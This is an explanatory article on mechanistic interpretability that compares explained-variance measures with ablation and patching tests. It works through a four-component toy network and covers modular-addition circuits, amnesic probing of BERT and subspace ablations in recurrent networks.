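# Faithfulness and causal necessity when neural network behaviour is decomposed into components

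## Background: components, interventions and a four-part example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The network has a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that were learned in training. For each input, it computes a second set of numbers, called activations, layer by layer until the last layer produces the output. Neither set is labelled with what its numbers do, so researchers divide the network into parts and try to work out what each part contributes to a behaviour, such as completing a factual sentence or copying a name from earlier in a text. Each part is called a *component*, and the division as a whole is called a *decomposition*.

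"Contributes" is ambiguous here. A component's activity can closely track a behaviour that would continue without it, and a component whose activity never changes can be necessary. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments on the network's internals. Most such experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's suitability to its modular structure and the way its parts combine by addition.

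### The residual stream

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first stage, several attention heads in parallel move information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the current token's vector. In the second, a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Each stage adds its output to the vector it received.

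Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream and treated it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it. In their vocabulary a component "reads" from the stream when it takes its input there and "writes" to it when it adds its output. Let h₀ be the initial vector, a₁ the output of the first attention stage and m₁ the output of the first MLP. After two layers the stream is

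h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and further layers only lengthen the sum. The attention terms split again. The usual description of an attention stage joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same answer: each head's output goes through its own block, and the stage adds up the results. So a₁ is itself a sum over heads.

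After the last layer, the transformer multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a *logit*, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so a logit of 12 for "Paris" is the sum of contributions from a head in layer 9, the MLP in layer 5 and the other components. Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream before each stage uses it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Barez and colleagues note that for a single fixed input, this mostly amounts to reweighting the terms by a common factor, so the logit can still be written as a sum of contributions.

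The terms in this sum are not independent. The transformer computes m₂ from h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂, so changing a₁ alters the stream directly and also alters m₁, a₂ and m₂. A component's share of a logit measures only what that component adds directly, whereas removing the component can also change what later components add. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the transformer as a graph in which any component can influence any later one, even if their layers are not adjacent. A *circuit* is a small part of that graph proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour.

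### Kinds of component

Heads and MLP blocks are the components that the architecture itself supplies. Li and Subramani counted only 234 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, from Alibaba. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, object that units this large play many unrelated roles across different texts. Single neurons give a finer division, with between 229,376 and 350,208 of them in the models that Li and Subramani examined. But many neurons have a similar defect. They are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common. A popular explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic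 neurons can also occur when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

A neuron corresponds to one axis of the space of activations, but a concept need not lie along an axis. Many analyses therefore use a *direction* as the component. A direction is a fixed vector, and its value on a given input is its dot product with the activations. In the residual stream there is no reason to favour the axes. Elhage and colleagues observed that if the whole stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model's behaviour would not change. Researchers therefore need another way to find the interesting directions, such as fitting a regression that predicts a property of the input from the activations and using its vector of coefficients.

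A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for many directions at once. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h of the first as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The dictionary usually has several times more directions than h has entries, but nearly all the weights z are zero on any one input. To achieve this, the standard training objective penalises both the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Each direction, together with its weight, is a *feature* of the SAE.

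A *transcoder* has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore stand in for a step of computation, whereas an SAE's features redescribe a state. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives what they call a replacement model.

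It is also possible to divide the weights and leave the activations alone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take this route because the functions inside a transcoder have a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the parameters that do the computing. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

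W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term measures how far the incoming vector points along v and outputs that amount of u. A matrix may have more such terms than it has rows or columns, and this leaves room for superposition. How far learned features and pieces of weights deserve trust as components is a separate matter, with tests of its own.

### Behaviour scores

An experiment on a component needs a number that measures the behaviour, called a *behaviour score*. For example, a language model should continue the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One possible score is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Rome". This score isolates the choice between the two answers, because a component that raises the logits of all city names equally leaves it unchanged.

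Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the other common scores, partly because it is close to linear in the residual stream. A head that writes +1 in favour of "Paris" gets a score of 1 whatever the other heads have written. Probability is not linear in this way. They point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't change until the right answer overtakes its rivals. However, the logit difference can rise merely because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

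The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the model's entire output with a reference. If P is the intact network's distribution over next tokens and Q the distribution after an intervention, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so it counts every departure, including one that makes the model better at the task. This is useful because some attention heads push against the right answer. Under the logit difference, an analysis that found half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones could appear to have recovered the whole behaviour. The drawback is that KL divergence also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

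*Cross-entropy loss* is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training a language model consists largely of reducing this loss, so it is a natural measure of general ability, though a coarse measure of any single behaviour. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures loss against the intact model's own predictions instead of the correct tokens, so the standard is the intact model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

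### Ablation

To *ablate* a component is to replace its value with one that carries no information about the current input, then run all later computation on the new value, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The effect of the ablation is the resulting change in the behaviour score. Formally, Li and Janson require the replacement value to be statistically independent of the input. Many values meet this condition. In the table, A(x) is the component's normal value on input x.

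| Replacement value | What goes in place of A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input |
| Mean | the average of A over a set of inputs |
| Resampled | A(x′), for another input x′ drawn at random from the set |
| Optimised constant | the single value that gives the lowest average loss over the set |
| Counterfactual | A(x′), where x′ is a copy of x with only the relevant detail changed |

Zero is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. The optimised constant has no general formula, so Li and Janson start at the mean and adjust the value step by step to reduce the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure for at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss no longer improves. The counterfactual value may reveal a good deal about x, because x′ depends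 on x, so Li and Janson call this a partial ablation. The choice of value matters because a replacement can pass misleading information to later components as well as remove information, and a component may look necessary under one value and unnecessary under another.

### Activation patching

Counterfactual replacement is one form of *activation patching*, which replaces a component's value on one input with its value on a chosen contrasting input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but gives one component its stored value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component is important for producing the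 answer.

Most outcomes fall somewhere in between, and Zhang and Nanda put them on a common scale. With LD for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome",

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Corruption lowers the difference by 8 and patching restores 6 of that, so the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

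This procedure, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run, is called *denoising*, and the experimenter checks whether the behaviour returns. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into a clean run, and the experimenter checks whether the behaviour breaks. Despite the names, neither requires random noise, although adding it to a prompt's token vectors is one way to corrupt the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda hold that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in the same way. A positive result in one experiment does not imply a positive result in the other.

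The components that patching can find depend on the contrasting prompt. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the contrast is the same phrase in Italian, patching locates the components that deal with the language of the text. If the contrast is "The Louvre is in", it locates those that deal with the landmark. Patching cannot find a component that has the same value in both runs, because swapping that value changes nothing.

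### The four-part example

No one can check these definitions by hand on a real language model, so a very small network is useful. It has one input, X, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and four components. A, B and C each equal X. D is always 1. The output is

Y = D × tanh(2(A + B))

where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. C does not occur in the formula: the network computes it, but nothing reads it.

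The behaviour is that the output follows the input, and the behaviour score is the average of X × Y. When X is +1, A + B is 2 and Y is tanh(4), about 0.9993. When X is −1, Y is about −0.9993. X × Y is about 0.9993 in both cases, so that is the intact network's score. A score of 0 would mean that the output is the same for both inputs, and a negative score would mean that the output tends to have the wrong sign.

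A and B represent redundant causes, two components that both drive the output with the same signal. C represents a bystander, which encodes X perfectly but passes that information to nothing else. D represents a constant that multiplies the whole output and contains no information about X.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses a phrase that fits C, "informationally relevant but not causally necessary". D poses the opposite puzzle. The formula shows which component is which, but a researcher studying a real network has only measurements: how much variation a component accounts for, how far the score moves after a small push, and what happens when the component is removed or when nearly everything else is removed. Which of these measurements justify saying that a component is needed?

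## What "explained variance" measures

Researchers often describe a component by the share of variance it explains, as in "this component explains 90% of the variance". Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, so the phrase means that the component accounts for most of the variation in some quantity across inputs. But several calculations go by the name "explained variance", and they can give the same component very different scores. It also matters which quantity is varying, which may be a layer's activations, the network's output or something in between.

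In the four-part example, the behaviour score is a single number averaged over both inputs, so it has no variance to explain. The shares of variance below are therefore for either the output Y or the sum inside the tanh, S = 2(A + B). Since A and B both equal X, S = 4X, which has mean 0 and variance 16.

### Reconstruction

Let Ŝ be an approximation of S. The explained variance of this reconstruction is

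1 − E[(S − Ŝ)²] / Var(S)

where E is the average over inputs. A perfect copy scores 100%, a constant guess at the mean scores 0%, and anything worse than that guess scores below zero. A contributes 2A to the sum, which is 2X. If that is the whole approximation, the error is also 2X, its average square is 4, and A explains 1 − 4/16, or 75%. B explains another 75% by the same arithmetic. C and D add nothing to S, so each scores 0%.

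For a sparse autoencoder the formula is the same, except that the squared errors and the variances are summed over all entries of the activation vector. The denominator needs checking, because dividing by the average square instead of the variance can inflate the result. If an activation has mean 10 and variance 1, always guessing 10 explains none of the variance, but dividing by the average square (101) would give 99%.

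Even with the right denominator, explained variance only measures how well the autoencoder copies the activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal interpretation of neural network computations with contribution decomposition*, trained autoencoders on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Some copied the activations of the network's channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image). Others copied the channels' contributions (estimates of how far each channel moved the top logit). The two kinds explained nearly the same share of the variance in their targets, 84% and 85% on average. But when Melander and colleagues used them to choose channels for ablation, they needed to remove fewer channels to destroy the recognition of a chosen class if they chose by contributions. An SAE can also explain most of the variance while finding few of the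 true features.

### Regression

A regression predicts the output from a component's activity Z with the best-fitting straight line, a + bZ. Its explained variance is

R² = 1 − E[(Y − a − bZ)²] / Var(Y)

which equals the squared correlation between Z and Y. For A the best line is Y = 0.9993A. It fits both inputs exactly, so R² is 100%. B and C equal A on every input and also get 100%. D never changes, so the best line is flat and D gets 0%.

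In a regression, the researcher supplies the coefficient b, whereas a reconstruction from contributions uses the coefficient that the network applies. For C, the network's coefficient is zero, but the regression replaces it with 0.9993 and so gives a full score to a component that the network doesn't use. A high R² therefore shows that the component predicts the output, which can be true even if the component has no effect on the output.

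Predictions in the other direction, from a layer's activations to a concept, have the same weakness. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained a microscope lens artefact. They then inserted the lens into test images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear probe (a simple model that predicts a concept from activations) assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts, even though the classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens.

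### Shares of a sum

A logit is a sum of contributions, so it seems natural to ask what share of its variance each term supplies. The answer is complicated by covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. For the sum in the example,

Var(S) = Var(2A) + Var(2B) + 2 Cov(2A, 2B) = 4 + 4 + 8

A supplies 4 of the 16 by itself and so does B. The other 8 exists only because A and B move together, and no fact about the network assigns it to one of them. The *covariance share* divides it equally. For a contribution c,

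share of c = Cov(c, S) / Var(S)

A's share is its covariance with S divided by the variance of S, which is 8/16, or 50%. The terms' shares always add up to 100%, because their covariances with S add up to the variance of S. Reconstruction instead counts the whole joint term twice, once for A and once for B, so each gets 12/16, or 75%, and the total is 150%. If A and B were uncorrelated, the joint term would be zero and the two methods would agree.

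| Calculation | Quantity explained | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on activity | output Y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reconstruction from contribution | sum S | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Covariance share | sum S | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A covariance share can be negative or exceed 100%. If one head contributes 3X to a logit and another contributes −X, the total is 2X and the shares are 150% and −50%. A negative share is a sensible description of a head that counteracts the rest, but it means the shares can't be read as fractions of a whole.

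Rane and colleagues compare several rules for dividing credit among correlated predictors in a regression. Marginal R² considers each predictor alone. Partial R² is based on what a predictor adds when all the others are already in the regression. Shapley R² averages what a predictor adds over every order in which the predictors could enter. Suppose A, B and C jointly predict Y. Each has a marginal R² of 100%, adds 0% after the other two, and has a Shapley share of 33%. No such rule can distinguish C from A, because the two have the same value on every input.

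When concepts are less strongly correlated, the data contain more information for separating their contributions. Rane and colleagues' method assigns shared variance to whichever concept contributes most strongly. They tested it on simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the network's activations, and obtained the true shares by intervening on the process that generated the images. When the irrelevant concepts' correlation with relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the variance attributed to them by marginal R² grew by a factor of 8 to 16. Under the new method, it grew by a factor of at most 1.2. The new method still had an error of 0.22 at the layer before the output, on a scale where 0 is exact recovery and 1 is complete disagreement, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

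### Variance due to a factor

In an analysis of variance (ANOVA), a researcher divides the variance of an outcome among the factors that influence it and the interactions between them. For factors that vary independently, the standard quantities are the Sobol indices, which bear the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a factor F,

first-order index = Var(E[Y | F]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all factors except F)] / Var(Y)

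The first-order index is the share of variance that F accounts for by itself, after averaging over everything else. The total index is the share that remains when everything except F is fixed, so it includes every interaction involving F.

The example has only one factor, X, and both of its indices are 100%. The indices differ if D becomes a second factor, a switch that is 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, independently of X. Y is now 0 half of the time. Knowing D alone does not change the expected output, which is 0 either way, so D's first-order index is 0%. But if X is fixed, the output still varies with D, and D's total index is 50%. X has a first-order index of 50% and a total index of 100%. Half of the variance comes from the interaction between X and D, which the first-order indices leave out and the total indices count twice.

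Research on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, uses a related measure called *fractional task variance*. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a unit's activity across the inputs of two tasks, then

FTV = (V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

The FTV is 1 for a unit that varies only in the first task and −1 for a unit that varies only in the second. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applies it to two tasks with no shared computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In softplus networks, the average absolute FTV was 0.74 and 74% of units counted as specialised, compared with 0.39 and 30% in tanh networks. The FTV depends only on the variance of the unit's own activity, not on the network's output. A unit like C could therefore count as perfectly "specialised" for a task to which it contributes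 nothing. For a unit like D, which is constant in both tasks, the FTV is undefined because the ratio is 0/0.

### Loss recovered

Reports on SAEs often give a percentage called *loss recovered* next to the explained variance. The researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and compares the loss with two reference points:

loss recovered = (L ablated − L reconstructed) / (L ablated − L intact)

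Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the model with the SAE's reconstruction has 3.2, and the model with the layer's activations set to zero has 10. The SAE has recovered 6.8/7, or 97%. If the researcher replaces the activations with their mean instead and the loss is only 5, the same SAE has recovered 1.8/2, or 90%. The percentage is a share of the loss increase caused by the ablation, although it looks like a share of variance, and a sufficiently destructive ablation will bring almost any reconstruction close to 100%.

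Explained variance and loss recovered can differ widely for the same replacement. In the four-part example, A's contribution alone explains 75% of the variance of S. If it replaces S, the behaviour score, used here in place of the loss, falls from tanh(4) = 0.9993 to tanh(2) = 0.964. The score would be 0 with S set to 0, so the replacement recovers 96% of it. The tanh is nearly flat in this range, so most of the error in S disappears before it reaches the output. Loss recovered is closer to a test of behaviour than explained variance is, because it involves running the altered network.

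### When a variance share is causal

The best-known objection to inferring causes from shares of variance comes from genetics. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), Richard Lewontin criticised dividing the variance of a human trait, such as IQ, into genetic and environmental shares and then treating the shares as the strengths of two causes. If two men build a wall and each lays bricks, we can count the bricks to find how much each man contributed. But we can't say how much each contributed if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, because every part of the wall depends on both. Genes and environment are like the second case, because the effect of each on an organism's development depends on the other.

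A variance share can still be calculated, but Lewontin's point was that it describes one population with its present mix of genotypes and environments. A different mix would give different shares, even if every organism developed by the same rules. Similarly, the switch D's share depends on the mix of inputs, although the network's formula stays the same. If D is on for a proportion p of inputs, its total index is 1 − p, so it explains less variance the more often it is on. The index is 50% when D is on for half of inputs, 1% when it is on for 99%, and 0% when it is always on, as in the original example.

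This leaves room for variance shares that do answer a causal question, namely what produces the differences in the population as it stands. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, give conditions for it. They put the explanatory variables V₁, V₂, … in a chosen order and credit each with the drop in unexplained variance when it joins those before it:

Δⱼ = E[Var(Y | V₁, …, Vⱼ₋₁)] − E[Var(Y | V₁, …, Vⱼ)]

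These terms and the remaining variance always add up to Var(Y). This follows from probability theory alone and holds for any order, though the individual terms change with the order.

To interpret Δⱼ causally, Saarela and Karvanen draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, including unmeasured causes. When causes come before their effects in the order, Δⱼ is causal if the variables before Vⱼ block every "back-door path", a route between Vⱼ and Y that begins with an arrow into Vⱼ. Such a path usually comes from a common cause of Vⱼ and Y. If all these paths are blocked, observing Vⱼ at some value and setting it to that value by intervention lead to the same expected outcome, given the earlier variables.

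Their running example decomposes variation in whether patients receive timely treatment, in the order social group, clinical condition, hospital. If something unmeasured affects both a patient's condition and the treatment, the share for clinical condition is not causal, because the path through the unmeasured cause is open. The shares for social group and hospital are still causal, since nothing in the graph influences group membership, and fixing group and condition blocks every back-door path from the hospital. A single decomposition can therefore contain both causal and merely statistical terms, so each term needs its own check.

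A neural network is an easier case than a hospital in one respect, because its computational graph is known, but applying the conditions to it gives a somewhat disappointing result. If we put X first in the four-part example, followed by A, B, C and D, every term is causal because there are no hidden causes. X gets 100% and each component gets 0%, because none of them varies once X is fixed. The same happens in any network that computes its activations deterministically from the input. If we leave out X and start with A, then A gets 100%, but this share doesn't meet the conditions, because X drives both A and B, which creates a back-door path from A through X and B to the output.

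So the causal share of D is correctly calculated as 0%, even though setting D to 0 would make the output 0 on every input. The share measures only how much D contributes to differences in the output as the inputs vary over their usual distribution, and D causes none of those differences. Setting D to 0 gives it a value that it never takes on that distribution.

### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) were early to report variance shares and ablations together, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. On their account, the network places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa) for five values of w, the "key frequencies", then combines these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). Each candidate answer c receives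 a logit built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which are largest when c is correct.

The explained variance was high at every stage. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Along the ten directions that the output weights read from the MLP, the predicted waves explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

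Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network's performance depended on these parts:

| Intervention | Loss afterwards (intact: about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

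Removing the ten directions left the network worse than uniform guessing, which gives a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. These results support a claim of necessity, which the 95% figure could not. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted cosines, the loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the missing 5% was making the network slightly worse and was not a small part of the mechanism that the analysis had failed to find. The weights that encode the input numbers also contained a component resembling C, a sixth prominent frequency that later parts of the network did not appear to use.

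*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) tested the account against a set of formal axioms and confirmed it. In the version it tested, the attention stage and the MLP's input weights together compute the sum of the angles. Later disputes have mainly been about how they do this.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The Pizza's logits carry an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so they depend on how far apart the two numbers are. They trained a transformer with fixed, uniform attention, isolated one circle at a time, and fitted both formulas to the resulting logits. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison,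 75% might have seemed like decent support for the Clock.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured this overlap directly by generating artificial logits from each formula. The Clock's terms explained 81% of the variance in pure Pizza logits, and vice versa. A better test was to add the Pizza's terms to a fit that already included the Clock's. This increased the explained variance by 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza logits, but never by more than 0.12 points for the team's trained networks.

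Those networks also show that a low share of explained variance can matter little. The Clock's terms explained 57% of the logit variance after ordinary training and 42% after training with a modified learning rule, yet the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every pair of numbers held out from training. The answer depends only on which logit is largest, and much of the variance doesn't affect which one that is. Sager and colleagues also ran ablations on the input frequencies, with random frequencies as a control. In the ordinarily trained networks, keeping only the six strongest frequencies left accuracy at 86%, compared with 40% for keeping six random ones. Removing the six strongest left accuracy at 19%, compared with 62% for removing six random ones.

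The shares also depend on the basis, the set of waves into which the researcher divides the activity. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies at once, rather than the few used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to analysing the networks with waves suited to addition. In a basis suited to multiplication, the input weights are sparse and the neurons fall into clear groups by frequency. The network turns multiplication into addition using a discrete logarithm, the modular-arithmetic counterpart of an ordinary logarithm.

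Recent work questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines the inputs to groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency. In both Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance and the points formed the same disc, as the Pizza predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues identified frequencies that the network depends on but were mistaken about how it combines them. Their ablations could not have revealed the mistake,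 because both algorithms use the same frequencies.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had already objected that earlier accounts described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. They also began with variance shares. In a Pizza network, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variance of most neurons' inputs and more than 98% of the variance of most neurons' output weights. From this pattern they worked out that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. They then used the weights to prove a bound on the approximation error that holds for every pair of inputs, without having to run the network on each pair.

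## Components that explain variance but are not needed, and the reverse

In the four-part example, a component's share of variance poorly predicts the effect of removing it. The table compares each component's R² with the behaviour score when only that component is set to zero. The intact network scores 0.9993.

| Component | R² for the output | Score with the component at zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.964 |
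| B | 100% | 0.964 |
| C | 100% | 0.9993 |
| D | 0% | 0 |

The two columns don't match, for three reasons. No part of the network uses C. It uses A, but B carries the same signal, so removing A lowers the score by only 3.5%. D is needed but explains no variance because it is constant. In a real network, a component that varies only slightly can also be needed while explaining little variance.

When an ablation has little effect, it is often hard to tell whether the component resembles A or C. In the example, if B is also set to zero, removing A lowers the score from 0.964 to 0, whereas removing C leaves it at 0.964. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which component, if any, is the equivalent of B.

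### Erasing a property from BERT

BERT is a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that linear probes can read from its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then had BERT's output layer predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

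| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy after erasing it | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

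The intact model's word accuracy was about 94%. Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information did not reduce word accuracy. The largest drop came from erasing the property that probes detected least well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word accuracy after erasure.

At this layer, phrase boundaries look like C. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses them earlier and that the last layer only retains a trace. When they hid the target word from BERT, as it is during training, erasing phrase ends lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so the information has a small use in that setting.

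The large drops in the table are less reliable than the zeros. INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase grammatical dependencies, and deleting that many would damage word prediction almost regardless of which ones they were. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that random deletions did more damage than INLP for two of them. They then tried mean projection, which calculates one direction per label from the average activations for that label. For fine-grained parts of speech, this method deleted 45 directions instead of 765. Word accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when 45 random directions were deleted.

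So BERT does use parts of speech, but much of the original fall to 12.3% came from removing other information along with them. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. Their objection hardly weakens that result, though, because deleting too much information can explain a large drop, and removing phrase boundaries did not cause one.

### Single axes and larger subspaces

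*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* contains a similar disagreement in much smaller networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla trained ten recurrent networks, each with 256 units, on a task devised by the neuroscientist Valerio Mante and colleagues. On each trial, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicating which one to judge. There are two possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

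They first looked for a single axis for each variable. For motion, they regressed its strength on the network's activity at the end of the trial and took the vector of coefficients, scaled to length 1, as the axis v. The R² was 0.77 for motion and 0.76 for colour. They then removed the axis from the activity h at every time step, replacing h with h − (h·v)v, and accuracy changed by less than 0.5%. Removing the context axis, which had an R² above 0.999, also changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, although this is a weaker test because the network receives the context signal again at every step.

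Next, they learned an invertible linear map that divides the activity into a motion subspace, a colour subspace and a remainder. They trained the map so that a linear readout could give the right answer about motion from the first subspace alone, and about colour from the second. Setting each part to zero gave these accuracies:

| Part at zero | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
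| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Without the motion subspace, the network performs at chance on motion but nearly as well as before on colour. Removing the colour subspace has the opposite effect. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. Saha and colleagues measure it with an index, the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones. The averages in the table give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

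A sufficiently flexible map might produce such a split in any network, so the study included two controls. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts had an average index of 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled motion and colour labels had an index of 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps trained on the true labels. These controls are good evidence that the split is real, but weaker evidence about the amount of damage, because a random subspace whose removal ruined both tasks equally would also have an index near zero.

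The networks read their answers from the activity, so if they still judge motion correctly after the axis is removed, the remaining activity must also carry information about motion. The single-axis result therefore doesn't show that the networks can do without this information. It also doesn't settle whether they use the axis as well, as in the case of A, or ignore it, as in the case of C.

The axis and the subspace also differ in both their number of dimensions and the method used to find them. The index rose as subspaces gained dimensions and levelled off at about 15 to 20, whereas the regression axis has only one. A 15-dimensional subspace found by regression might have done just as well as the learned one. The training procedure also saved whichever version of the map did best on a proxy for the index, which may have inflated the result somewhat, although the final ablations used new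 trials.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a simple example to show how information survives such an ablation. Suppose a layer stores a binary quantity y twice, so that its activations are (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a newly trained probe can read y from the second. Jiang tested for this in small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (a newer recurrent design) trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

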